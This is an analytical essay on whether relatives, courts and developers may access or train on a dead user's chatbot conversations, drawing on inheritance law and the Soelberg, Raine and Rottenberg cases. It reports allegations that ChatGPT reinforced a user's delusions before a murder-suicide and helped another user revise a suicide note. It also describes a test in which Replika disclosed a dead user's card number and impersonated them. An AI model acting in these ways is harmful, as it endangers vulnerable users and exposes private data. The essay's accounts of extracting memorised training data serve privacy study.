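Yahoo's successor, Oath Holdings (2018), asked the U.S. Supreme Court whether an estate's administrator can consent for a user who never indicated consent. The court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to the Harvard Law Review comment *Ajemian v. Yahoo!, Inc* (2018). The question is fair because if Marian's son is her representative, he could consent on her behalf to a disclosure to himself. The uniform act avoids this by requiring Marian's own consent or a court order.

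Allowing representatives to consent could also help the estate's opponents. American courts have ordered parties to lawsuits to authorise the release of their own stored messages, according to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026). If Marian's brother sued her estate, he might ask a court to make her representative consent in the same way. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, propose amending the act to make clear that key exceptions permit disclosure but don't require it. That would confirm that a developer may refuse to disclose messages even when a representative's consent is valid.

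### Is talking to a chatbot a communication?

Legislators wrote both statutes with messages between people in mind. Arguably, Marian was no more communicating with anyone when she typed to a chatbot than if she had typed into a word processor.

In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the federal act clearly covers chats. She notes that for more than 20 years American courts have treated what passes between a person's browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries and information typed into online forms as the contents of communications. She thinks the same applies to prompts and a chatbot's replies. Pell and Salgado take a similar view of prompts, and argue that a communication doesn't need a second party.

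The federal government may also think the Stored Communications Act covers OpenAI. A Homeland Security agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant for a user's OpenAI data, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have just copied the wording from an old application. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* likewise includes OpenAI among the companies that federal communications-privacy law governs. But Colorado Lawyer reported in mid-2026 that no published decision had directly decided whether a conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication.

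Even if it is, somebody has to decide who received Marian's messages. The federal act allows disclosure if the sender or the recipient consents. If the developer is the recipient, it could seemingly give that consent, and the act would do little to protect her. On Pell and Salgado's view, there is no second party, so only Marian or someone acting for her can consent.

A California case raises a different doubt. Adrian Pina, awaiting trial for his brother's murder, wanted his brother's social-media records for his defence. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that the federal act didn't stop Meta and Snap from disclosing users' content, because both could access and use it for their own business purposes. A developer that trains on its users' chats looks much like these companies. The case then went to the California Supreme Court, where the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) filed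 a brief, so the appeal court's ruling is a weak basis for predicting what would happen to chatbot users.

These questions matter a great deal to heirs because the uniform act restricts access to "content", which the Uniform Law Commission explains covers only communications that federal law protects. A representative can have other private records, such as bank statements and stored photos, unless the user prohibited it. If courts decided that chats are not communications, or that developers who train on them are outside the federal act, Marian's transcript could fall under this more open default. She never looked at her training setting, and leaving it on may have made it easier for her son to read her chats.

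### The German Facebook ruling

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled very differently in July 2018. A 15-year-old girl had died in 2012 after an underground train hit her in Berlin. Her parents hoped that her Facebook messages would show whether she had killed herself, partly because the driver was seeking compensation from them. Her mother had the password but couldn't log in, because Facebook had turned the account into a memorial page after learning of the death.

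The court held that the girl's contract with Facebook had passed to her parents as her heirs. Under German law, heirs take over a dead person's legal position as a whole, including most contracts. Facebook argued that the contract was too personal to inherit. The judges disagreed because the service was to deliver messages to an account, whoever held it. They also held that Facebook's rules on memorial pages could not take the heirs' rights away.

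Facebook's best argument was that the girl's friends had written to her, not to her parents. The court answered that senders can expect Facebook to keep a message from strangers, but cannot control what happens once it arrives. As with a letter, the recipient might show it to someone, and if she dies, her heirs might read it. German inheritance law has long assumed that letters and diaries pass to the heirs however intimate they are, and the judges saw no reason to treat digital messages differently. Neither telecommunications secrecy nor data-protection law prevented the heirs from having access.

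Facebook then gave the parents a USB stick with a PDF of more than 14,000 pages. In 2020 the same court ruled that this was not enough. It said the parents must be able to look around the account as their daughter could, but not post or send messages from it.

On this reasoning, Marian's son would have a strong claim in Germany, and he wouldn't have to show that she had consented. His claim might even be easier to make than the parents' because there are no friends on the other side of the conversation to protect. The transcript mentions her brother, but letters often mention other people too. The ruling gives Marian herself little protection, since her heirs get everything if she said nothing about the messages. Under the American act, her silence would be a reason to keep them closed.

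### A new kind of property in English law

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things a person can physically possess, such as a notebook, and rights a person can enforce in court, such as a debt. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, something can be property even if it is neither. Parliament mainly had in mind crypto-tokens, which had been hard to fit into either category.

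The act doesn't list what qualifies, and leaves that to the courts. A transcript is unlikely to qualify, because Marian would still have it after sending someone a copy, whereas she would no longer have a bitcoin she had sent. English courts have generally refused to treat information as property, and the act doesn't require them to change that. It also has no rules on dead users' accounts and gives heirs no right to demand data from a company. If Marian had lived in England, her children would inherit her copyright, but they would still depend on the developer's terms or goodwill to see what she wrote.

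### Should intimate records be inherited by default?

Kreiczer-Levy and Donyets-Kedar, writing only about personal social-media profiles with no commercial value, think lawyers have been too quick to treat online accounts as part of an inheritance. Social networks make money from data, so they encourage users to post passing thoughts and then preserve everything. The company's interests therefore influence what goes into a profile, even though it looks like a self-portrait. Heirs who inherit the profile as a memorial receive a "flawed, partial, hyper-documented" version of the person. Kreiczer-Levy and Donyets-Kedar think the question of how to protect the user's agency, meaning her ability to shape who she is through her own actions, should come before the question of whether the profile is property.

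This argument only partly applies to a chatbot. Marian wasn't writing for an audience, and much of what she wrote was probably more honest than anything she would have posted. But a chatbot's follow-up questions can draw out more than a person meant to say. The argument also applies well to stored memory, because the system writes it. If Marian's memory contained the line "User does not trust her children with bad news," her son might read it as his mother's judgement of him, even though it was the system's summary of one bad evening.

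Privacy is a simpler reason not to hand over intimate records by default. If the developer wrongly refuses the son, a court can correct the mistake later, as long as the transcript still exists, but nobody can undo the disclosure once he has read it. Kreiczer-Levy and Donyets-Kedar also mention a survey in which Americans thought the law should "err on the side of privacy" when people die without recording a preference.

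One argument for passing the conversations to heirs is that we already let heirs read diaries, which can be at least as intimate as transcripts. A diary goes to the family with the writer's other belongings, and no official asks whether she would have minded. If she kept it in a safe-deposit box, the bank would normally let her executor open the box, even though it might contain secrets. It seems arbitrary to give a technology company a power over a family's papers that a bank lacks.

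But the rule for diaries may be based more on practicality than on any judgement about what diarists want. Somebody has to clear the house, and the law could hardly stop that person from opening a notebook. Diarists can also plan for this. The English poet Philip Larkin asked on his deathbed for his diaries to be destroyed, and his former secretary shredded them unread. Marian could have deleted her chats, but without a notebook in a drawer to remind her, she may not have thought that someone would one day sort through them.

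The developer's role in producing the transcript also matters. The bank stores the box but has no part in writing the diary. Marian's chatbot answered her questions about her illness, so her transcript is more like the notes of a conversation with a doctor than a diary in a vault. But the developer sells the service to anyone for any use, and some people do use it as a diary. A court that had only the account name would not know which kind of transcript it was dealing with.

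The law could separate ownership from access instead of choosing one comparison for everything. Marian's children could inherit her copyright while the transcript stayed closed unless she had agreed to open it. The uniform act already comes close to this for any chats that count as protected communications. Her children would own the rights to a text they could not read, which sounds strange, but they could stop others from publishing her words without learning the secret she kept from them.

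## What should happen when relatives ask to see the conversations?

Since inheritance law rarely gives relatives a clear right to a dead user's chats, developers often decide for themselves whether to hand them over. In one case OpenAI refused, and its refusal became part of a lawsuit over two deaths.

### The Soelberg and Raine cases

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut in early August 2025. He had been talking to ChatGPT for months. In December 2025, the executor of Adams's estate, First County Bank, sued OpenAI, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*. The bank alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's belief that people were plotting against him, listed more than ten attempts on his life, and told him that his mother's blinking printer was a surveillance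 device.

The bank drew on conversations that Soelberg had posted on social media. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI declined to give Adams's estate the full chat history (Fortune, 2025). Ars Technica reported that OpenAI cited confidentiality as its reason. According to the complaint, users own their chats under OpenAI's own terms, so Soelberg's now belong to his estate, and the company is using confidentiality to suppress evidence.

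The ownership argument is weak because owning a text doesn't entitle anyone to the developer's copy of it. It also doesn't help Adams's estate, since she typed none of the messages and would not have owned them. Her estate has a better argument if the chats contributed to her death, because they would then be evidence of how she died, and a victim's claim to evidence doesn't depend on owning it.

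OpenAI acted differently in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations after his death and quoted from them when they sued the company that August. OpenAI replied in November that they had quoted selectively and that the court should see the full context. It then filed the transcripts under seal, so the judge could read them but the public could not.

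A sealed court filing exposes a dead user much less than handing his chats to whoever asks, and OpenAI could defend both positions on that basis. But this doesn't justify leaving the choice to OpenAI, because a company accused of contributing to a death has an obvious interest in producing transcripts that help it and withholding those that don't. A fairer rule would let the other side's lawyers read any dead user's transcript that the developer's lawyers can use, under the same restrictions.

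Neither case has settled the matter. In February 2026, the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined them to ten others, over the objections of Adam's father and First County Bank. It paused all twelve and barred motions about discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents, until a new judge took over. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the families' lawyers expected 50 or more. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the count at 33 on 1 December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

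Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI separately in federal court on 29 December 2025. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the estate's case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to his suicide, while the bank's is about the killing of his mother. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, because a chatbot might encourage violence towards others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse.

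None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT contributed to either death, or who may read Soelberg's logs. The bank's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Courthouse News that the logs "promise to document that pattern in detail", but his client didn't have all of them, so he was predicting what they would show. The unposted chats might also show ChatGPT urging Soelberg to see a doctor.

OpenAI's confidentiality argument is harder to sustain in the federal case, because Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, represents the user himself. If she can consent for him, as the *Ajemian* ruling allows in Massachusetts, OpenAI can hardly say it is refusing her to protect him. It would have a better reason to refuse his mother's estate, which might use the logs to sue Soelberg's.

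A transcript might not be enough for either estate. Daily Journal reports that the plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT's memory features deepened Soelberg's psychosis. Stored memory can influence a reply without appearing in the conversation, so anyone investigating that claim would need to know what the system had recorded about him and when.

### What Sophie Rottenberg's parents found

Some families read the conversations without asking a company. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents searched her journals and voice memos for an explanation. In July her best friend thought to check her ChatGPT history, and they discovered that she had confided for months in an AI therapist she called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the logs in a New York Times essay that August.

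Sophie had been seeing a human therapist too, but she told Harry that she had hidden her suicidal thoughts from everyone and meant to keep hiding them. Harry repeatedly advised her to seek professional help. About two months before her death, she told her parents that she was suicidal. Her last note to them had puzzled them because it didn't sound like her. They learned from the logs that she had asked Harry to improve it so that it would hurt them less.

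Reiley argued that the chatbot had made it easier for her daughter, Sophie, to hide how ill she was, though she didn't accuse it of killing her. She also asked whether such systems should have to report danger, as human therapists sometimes must. Readers could not have considered that question if the logs had stayed closed.

It is hard to say whether reading the conversations wronged Sophie. She hid her thoughts partly to spare her family, and by July they already knew the worst. But suicidal people may say things about their parents that they would never want their parents to read. Publishing the conversations also went much further than reading them. Sophie might have accepted publication for the sake of other patients, but nobody could ask her.

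The Raines and Sophie's parents got the logs because they could get into an account or a device. A family whose relative used a strong password and shared it with nobody would not have seen them. Whether a family gets access has little to do with what the user wanted, since people choose passwords mostly to keep out thieves.

### What developers offer relatives

When the bank sued in December 2025, OpenAI had no published policy on what happens to a user's chats after death, Ars Technica noted. On its help page about deleting accounts, OpenAI now tells survivors how to stop a subscription through Apple or Google, and lets them ask its support staff to review a charge or delete the account. It describes no way for them to see the chats.

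Other technology companies have had longer to develop procedures, and an appendix to the paper by van Kempen and colleagues summarises several of them. These rules cover accounts in general, so they don't settle how, for example, Google would treat Gemini chats or Microsoft would treat Copilot chats.

| Company | What survivors can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help with charges and deletion | No described access to chats |
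| Google | Deletion, any funds in the account, or a request for data | Google must accept the request as valid, and it must come from a close relative or authorised representative |
| Apple | Selected iCloud data, for a contact the user chose | Needs an access key and a death certificate, and excludes saved passwords and payment details |
| Microsoft | Data in Outlook, OneDrive and similar accounts | Needs a court order or subpoena |
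| Meta (Facebook) | Management of a memorial page, for a contact the user chose | The contact cannot read messages |
| X | Deactivation of the account | No access to its contents |

Smaller chatbot companies matter at least as much, because people use companion apps for intimate conversation. Users of Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, can ask the company to delete their chat history, but van Kempen and colleagues found no clear timeline for some data the company keeps for legal or safety reasons. When they asked Replika what would happen after a user's death, the chatbot replied that nothing was deleted automatically and that there was no reliable way to verify a death, and it referred them to customer support. A family shouldn't rely on that answer, because a chatbot can be wrong about its own company's procedures.

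OpenAI's procedure makes it easier for a family to delete a conversation than to read it. This is sensible if privacy is the only concern, but deletion can also do harm. Suppose Marian's daughter, upset by her brother's questions, asks OpenAI to delete the account. If OpenAI agrees, the transcript is gone within 30 days, and her brother loses the chance to show a court that he needs it. A violent husband could use the same procedure to delete his dead wife's description of what he did to her.

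A developer could avoid this by closing the account to everyone when it learns of the death and waiting, perhaps for a year, before deleting anything. The wait could be shorter for users who had asked for deletion. Waiting leaves the secrets in storage longer, so hackers might steal them or a court might order their release. But the developer had probably planned to keep them anyway, and a closed account is safer than an open one whose password someone might find written down at home.

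### When a relative asks the chatbot

Relatives who are already logged in may not write to the company at all. They can ask the chatbot what it knows.

Van Kempen and colleagues tested roughly this situation. They opened six accounts, three with ChatGPT and three with Replika, and gave each an invented person's name, age, country, hobbies and credit card number. A day later they asked the chatbots six questions. In three, the user asked whether the company would delete the chats after the user died, how it would verify the death, and whether the user's children could inherit the account. In the other three, someone who said the account belonged to a dead friend asked the chatbot to delete the history as the friend had wished, reveal the friend's age and card number, and pretend to be the friend.

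Replika complied with the last two requests and ChatGPT refused them. These requests were a fairly easy test, because a chatbot can learn to withhold card numbers without understanding anything about the dead. Marian's son would ask a harder question, such as "What did my mother say about me?"

The chatbot often can't tell who is asking. If Marian's son types "What have I told you about my son?", the question will look like Marian's, and the chatbot will answer it. A refusal can therefore affect only relatives who admit who they are, so an honest son may get less from the chatbot than a dishonest one. Even after a refusal, the honest son can still scroll through the chat history and read everything.

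I think a refusal can still serve a purpose, at least in some cases, because the model can give him things that he can't get by scrolling through the conversations.

The AI system can search two years of chats in seconds, repeat a stored memory after Marian has deleted the chat it came from, and give an opinion about what she felt. The opinion is the most dangerous because, like a stored memory, it can make a feeling from one bad evening look like a settled judgement.

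The companies' published principles for their models give some general guidance. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant not to respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, and suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the best overall response.

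The people who might tell a chatbot "this was my mother's account, what did she say about me?" include grieving children whose mothers gave them the password, estranged children whose mothers did not, and people who are lying about the death. A reply that suits most of them would express sympathy and explain that the chatbot won't pass on or interpret what the user said in private. It could then direct the relative to the developer's procedure for a user's death. The chatbot shouldn't lie by claiming to remember nothing, which a relative with the password could disprove by opening the history.

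This would frustrate a daughter whose mother had told her, "Ask it anything you like when I'm gone." But she could still read the transcript, so she would lose only some convenience and an unreliable interpretation. If the mother had recorded the permission in the account, the chatbot could follow it.

The model should also be slow to delete anything. If someone says a dead friend wanted something deleted, a short delay would do little harm if that is true, and could save the only copy if it isn't.

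Better behaviour by the model can't replace a lock on the account. Once the developer has seen a death certificate, it can block all logins, whether or not the relatives trying to log in are honest. If someone falsely reports a living user as dead, the user could prove they are alive and get the account back.

### Reasons to open a transcript and reasons to keep it closed

Relatives ask for conversations for several reasons, and these differ in how much they justify.

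Settling the estate usually requires a few facts. Marian may have told the chatbot where she kept her will, or that she owed a neighbour money. Her representative needs those facts, but he doesn't need to read about her illness to get them.

*Holding a company to account* may require the whole transcript, including the parts that embarrass the dead person, because a court can't tell from a few exchanges that one side picked whether a chatbot encouraged a suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another 2026 case, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. If confidentiality kept such conversations from every court, developers would be safest from lawsuits when their products had done the most harm.

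*Explaining a death* is a strong reason when the death was sudden or nobody understands it. Sophie's parents had spent five months looking for an answer. Marian's son has a weaker case because he knows what killed her. He wants to know when she found out and why she kept it from him. He may be able to find the date in her medical records. He could learn her reasons only from the transcript, but those are what she is most likely to have wanted to keep to herself.

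Grieving relatives may want to read the conversations even when there is nothing to find out. A daughter may want to hear her mother's way of putting things again. Her wish deserves sympathy, but it is hard to predict whether reading will comfort her. She may find affection, or a complaint about her that her mother would soon have taken back.

The most serious argument for refusing is that people often talk to a chatbot about the relatives who will later ask for the transcript. A woman might describe her husband's violence, or a teenager might say that he is gay and that his father would throw him out. If either user died, that husband or father would be the next of kin. A rule that gives transcripts to close relatives would therefore give some transcripts to the people the users feared most, and the developer couldn't know which ones without reading the conversations.

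The transcript also contains other people's secrets. Marian's brother, for example, has never agreed to let his nephew read her account of the siblings' quarrel. A developer that regularly gave chats to families would also make living users more guarded. The courts feared the same effect on clients and patients if lawyers' and doctors' duty of confidentiality ended at death.

Developers should refuse access by default, even if, as a defender of access could argue, these dangers are rare and most families are loving. A court can correct a wrongful refusal later, but nobody can undo a disclosure. A violent husband who reads his wife's account of him, for example, may go after the friend who helped her. Refusal is the right default only if the developer preserves the record and gives relatives a real way to challenge the decision.

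### Access through courts and coroners

OpenAI has a fuller procedure for governments than for families. Its *Government User Data Request Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), in force since January 2026, requires American law-enforcement agencies to have a warrant or its equivalent to get the content of a user's chats. A subpoena, which is usually easier to get, is enough for information other than content. OpenAI Ireland, which serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, requires a judge-authorised order before giving data to Irish agencies.

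The policy applies to official representatives of government agencies, which would seem to include a public *coroner*, who investigates sudden or unexplained deaths. A coroner who can issue only a subpoena might learn when Soelberg used ChatGPT but not what he wrote. OpenAI also makes exceptions for emergencies, but these are for preventing a death or serious injury, so they would rarely help someone investigating a death.

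Under its policy, OpenAI normally notifies users before it gives their data to a government, so that they can object. A dead user can't object, and a relative who still reads her email might learn about the investigation from the notice. OpenAI will also preserve a user's data for 90 days at an American agency's request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. The policy excludes private litigants, so a family that fears someone will delete the chats can't use it to have them preserved.

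Families who sue have to rely on the court instead, and courts have ordered OpenAI to produce conversations. In the newspapers' copyright case, a judge ordered it to hand over 20 million anonymised logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI had objected on privacy grounds but had not explained how users were at risk when a court order already limited who could see the material. A district judge upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

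Removing names wouldn't protect Soelberg, because everyone in his case would know whose logs they were reading. But a court has also ordered OpenAI to provide a named user's chats. In April 2026 a woman sued the company, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Within days a California judge told OpenAI to keep his account suspended and provide copies of his chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). If a court can override a living man's privacy that quickly for someone else's safety, even though he could still suffer from the disclosure, a dead man's privacy shouldn't be an absolute barrier to finding out how his mother died. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the woman feared an attack, which made her request more urgent than that of Adams's estate.

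Courts sometimes refuse access as well. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reported that a New York judge, Rhonda Fischer, blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit because they were legal research and preparation for litigation. A judge can distinguish such records from the rest of a person's chats, but a developer's support staff probably can't, and relatives have little reason to trust them to try.

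### British rules on dead children's data

British law gives bereaved parents more help, but only when the user was under 18. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a coroner investigating a child's death can ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, to obtain information from online services about what the child did and saw on them. The largest services must also explain how parents can ask for information about a dead child's use of the service. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a way to make companies preserve this data for the coroner.

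These rules cover only some chatbots. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act for search engines and for services on which users encounter one another's content. Ofcom says it covers sites where users share chatbots they have made, as on Character.AI, and chatbots that search across websites. A chatbot that only talks to one user and doesn't search the web can fall outside it. So a coroner's access to a child's last conversations may depend on whether the chatbot had a search function, which is irrelevant to why the coroner needs them. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but this would not by itself extend the coroner's powers.

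It makes sense to treat children differently. Parents are responsible for a child's safety, and a 13-year-old can't expect as much privacy from them as Marian could from her grown son. But children also confide things about their parents, sometimes including abuse. Going through a coroner is better than sending the transcript straight to the parents, because the coroner can investigate the parents too.

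Families of adults who have died can't use these rules. Coroners in England and Wales have a general power to demand documents, whatever the dead person's age, but it is hard to enforce against an uncooperative company in California.

### Disclosing part of a transcript

A developer doesn't have to choose between giving relatives everything and giving them nothing.

It could ask a *neutral reviewer*, independent of both the company and the family, to read the transcript and answer a specific question. This would work well for the estate, because the reviewer could report that Marian owed a neighbour £2,000 and leave out everything else. The reviewer could also notice that a user was afraid of the person now asking for her chats. But a stranger would read two years of Marian's confidences, and somebody would have to pay for the reviewer's time.

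A reviewer helps much less when the answer itself is what the user wanted to keep secret. If Marian's son asks when she learned that she was dying, even a one-line reply that leaves out the details tells him most of what she hid.

*Disclosure for a limited purpose* suits lawsuits. A judge can let the lawyers and their experts read the full transcript, forbid them to use it for anything else, and punish anyone who does. The Adams estate could test its claims without making all of Soelberg's conversations public. This protection is weaker for a family, because a son can't forget his mother's reasons once he has read them. It also tends to weaken at trial, when lawyers may want to quote the chats in open court.

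A *summary* would be cheaper to produce, especially if an AI system wrote it, and no human would need to read the original. But relatives couldn't check it without the transcript, and a company facing a lawsuit shouldn't be summarising the evidence against itself. Summaries also lose wording that can matter a great deal. "She asked for help with a letter" would have accurately described one of Sophie's last exchanges without telling her parents why her note sounded wrong.

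Giving access only to courts avoids leaving the decision to the developer, but it favours families who can afford lawyers. John Ajemian's brother and sister were still in court over his emails eleven years after he died. A courts-only rule could also encourage people to sue a developer just to find out what happened. Coroners could help, because an inquiry into a death doesn't require the family to accuse anyone.

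Access to the conversations should probably depend on the reason for the request. The developer would close the account and preserve the record. A reviewer would search the conversations for facts the estate needs, while courts and coroners could see the full transcript when a death is in dispute. Relatives with other reasons would need some sign that the user had agreed to share the conversations. A developer could do most of this without new laws, although in the United States it would need to make sure that federal communications law allowed each disclosure.

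Under this arrangement Marian's son wouldn't get the transcript. He could learn about any debts, and if he is her executor, he could ask her doctors when she was diagnosed. He might never find out why she didn't tell him. That is a real loss, and it would be a mistake to tell him the refusal is for his own good. The developer would refuse because Marian had two years to tell him and chose not to, and he has no evidence that she wanted the developer to do it for her.

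## May a dead user's conversations be used to train later models?

The developer could refuse to show Marian's transcript to her son and still train its next model on it. That training could break the duty to use her disclosures only as she allowed, even if nobody ever read what she wrote. The new model would also have a small chance of repeating some of her words to a stranger.

### How conversations get into a training set

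A developer first checks which conversations it may use, normally through a setting in each user's account. It separates them from the accounts, tries to remove identifying details and picks out the useful ones. It trains the model directly on some of these and uses others to find and correct bad answers. Google's reviewers, for example, judge whether Gemini's replies were inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve the model.

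In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues examined the privacy policies of six American developers and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Four seemed to include children's chats, and a child who dies at 14 never gets the chance to reconsider that use when older.

The table compares the terms of three of these companies, taken mainly from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's privacy pages.

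| | OpenAI (ChatGPT), November 2026 | Anthropic (Claude), August 2026 | Google (Gemini), August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | "Improve the model for everyone", on by default in personal accounts | The user chooses at sign-up and can change it later | "Keep Activity"; Google trains on chats while it is on |
| What the company may use even with the setting off | Conversations the user rated, and some sessions in programmes for sensitive security work | Conversations the user rated, and those flagged for safety review | Recent chats the user sent with feedback, and anonymised data made from chats |
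| What stays out of training | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |

The exceptions could matter a great deal to someone like Marian. If she typed one night that she couldn't see the point of going on, an automatic check might flag the conversation. Under terms like Anthropic's, the company could then use it to train its safeguards team's models even if she had refused training, and this might be the conversation she would most want kept out of training. The exception has a good purpose, since those models may help to identify other people in danger.

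Turning off a training setting also does almost nothing once the user has died. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out, and turning off Google's setting likewise affects only future chats. If Marian's daughter logged in and switched training off, the change would not cover anything her mother wrote. Asking for deletion would do more, though it would not remove the copies that OpenAI has already de-identified.

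### Terms that change after a death

Under an earlier policy, Anthropic told users, "We will not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models." It made exceptions for conversations flagged for safety review and for those that users had reported or explicitly agreed to share. In August 2025 it announced a change that Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Existing users had until 8 October to make a choice, and after that they had to make one to keep using Claude.

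Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) limits the change to "new or resumed chats and coding sessions". So if a man confided in Claude for a year and died in July 2025, the old promise still covers everything he wrote.

The word "resumed" leaves a gap, however. Suppose his widow opened the account that November, found a long conversation about their marriage and typed a reply. She would have had to choose a training setting first. If she allowed training, Anthropic could treat the chat as resumed and use "the entire related conversation", so her reply might make everything her husband had said in it available for training. Locking the account would prevent this, but only if the company knew he had died.

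Marian died in 2026, so if her chatbot had been Claude, she would have had to make the choice herself. An ill user who wants to get back to her conversation may click whatever lets her continue, but Marian would at least have had a chance to refuse.

In 2025, Meta told adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe that it would train AI on their public posts unless they objected. If Meta received no objection, the use was "deemed approved", according to an Icelandic government page (Island.is, *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence*, 2025). Malta's data-protection authority said that people who wanted to keep their past posts out had to object by the end of May (IDPC, *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, 2025). Hamburg's data-protection authority warned that a later objection could not reverse training already done (HmbBfDI, 2025).

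Public posts are less intimate than Marian's chats, but the scheme has the same flaw for anyone who died before the notice arrived. Silence is some evidence of agreement when a person has read a question and could easily have answered no, but these people could do neither, so their silence is not evidence that they agreed. This is another reason to hold a company to the terms that applied when the user last used the service. A relative's failure to object should not count as agreement either.

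To follow this rule, a developer would have to record which terms applied to each conversation. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists seven sets of changes between December 2024 and July 2026. Most were minor, but a company that didn't keep track could easily apply the latest version to everyone.

### What a user agreed to

The question is harder when the terms stay the same but the technology changes. A user who let a company use their conversations to "improve its models" in 2024 may have pictured a slightly better chatbot. The same words could cover a model that an insurer uses in 2032 to assess sick applicants.

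If consent covered only the models the user knew about, it would expire every few months, even for living users. People who give tissue to medical research also consent without knowing which studies will use it. A fairer test is whether the user could reasonably have expected that kind of use. Training a later chatbot to answer questions about illness would pass this test, but training a system to turn down insurance claims would not, even if a lawyer could argue that "improve" covers it.

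OpenAI's European policy allows the company to transfer personal data to a successor if it is sold or goes bankrupt. Its promises to users who have died should bind the successor too.

In Europe, OpenAI and Google rely mainly on "legitimate interests", rather than consent, to train models on users' conversations. This legal ground lets a company use data without asking the person, provided its reasons outweigh the effect on them. A living user can object, but the GDPR doesn't cover the dead. In a country without its own rules on dead people's data, a dead user's conversations are protected mainly by what the company promised her.

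### What a model can retain

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* compares a trained model to a teacher who has studied a subject and can explain it without copying from the book. The comparison fits most text, but not the passages that a model can reproduce. Researchers call these passages *memorised*, and they call getting them out of the model *extraction*.

In the usual extraction test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Extracting books from production language models*, a paper from January 2026, found that extraction remains a risk in commercial systems despite their safeguards.

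*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) lists repetition as one of the strongest influences on whether a model memorises a passage. Each time a passage comes up in training, the software adjusts the model to make that passage a little more likely. Adjustments for other text may outweigh the effect of a single appearance, but a passage that appears a hundred times produces a hundred adjustments in the same direction. The paper also notes that a passage may not appear when the model always chooses the most likely next word, but may appear if someone asks repeatedly and lets the answers vary.

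A model can also reproduce text that appeared only once in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined 1,767 passages that an open model called Comma had copied from its training data without any prompt. The first 50 tokens appeared at least 100 times in the data for 40 per cent of the passages, but only once for 18 per cent.

Some other studies have exaggerated the danger. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) criticises researchers who count very short passages as memorised, or whose prompts give the answer away. If someone types "My mother never told us she had" and the model adds "cancer", it may have just guessed the obvious word. To show that the model had memorised the sentence, a researcher would have to compare it with similar sentences that were not in the training data. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable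 Information?* (2026) similarly argues that, in studies of leaked personal details, cues in the prompt can account for some of what the model produces.

### How much of the training data would be Marian's?

Suppose Marian and her chatbot exchanged about 1,000 words a day, or roughly 1,400 tokens. Over two years that comes to about a million tokens. If the developer trained its next model on 20 trillion tokens, an assumed but realistic figure, her share would be:

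1 million ÷ 20 trillion = 1 in 20 million, or 0.000005 per cent

Marian's share of the training data could be much larger in a later stage of training, because developers usually finish a model on smaller, more specialised sets. If the developer built a set from the conversations of 10,000 patients who had each written as much as she had, her share would be one in 10,000, which is 2,000 times greater. Her conversations would also be most useful in a set of this kind.

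Even the smaller figure doesn't rule out a leak. It measures how much of the data is hers, but a leak is possible if the model memorises just one of her sentences. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare or unique passages among those that models may be more likely to memorise, and a person describing her own illness and family writes many sentences that nobody else has written.

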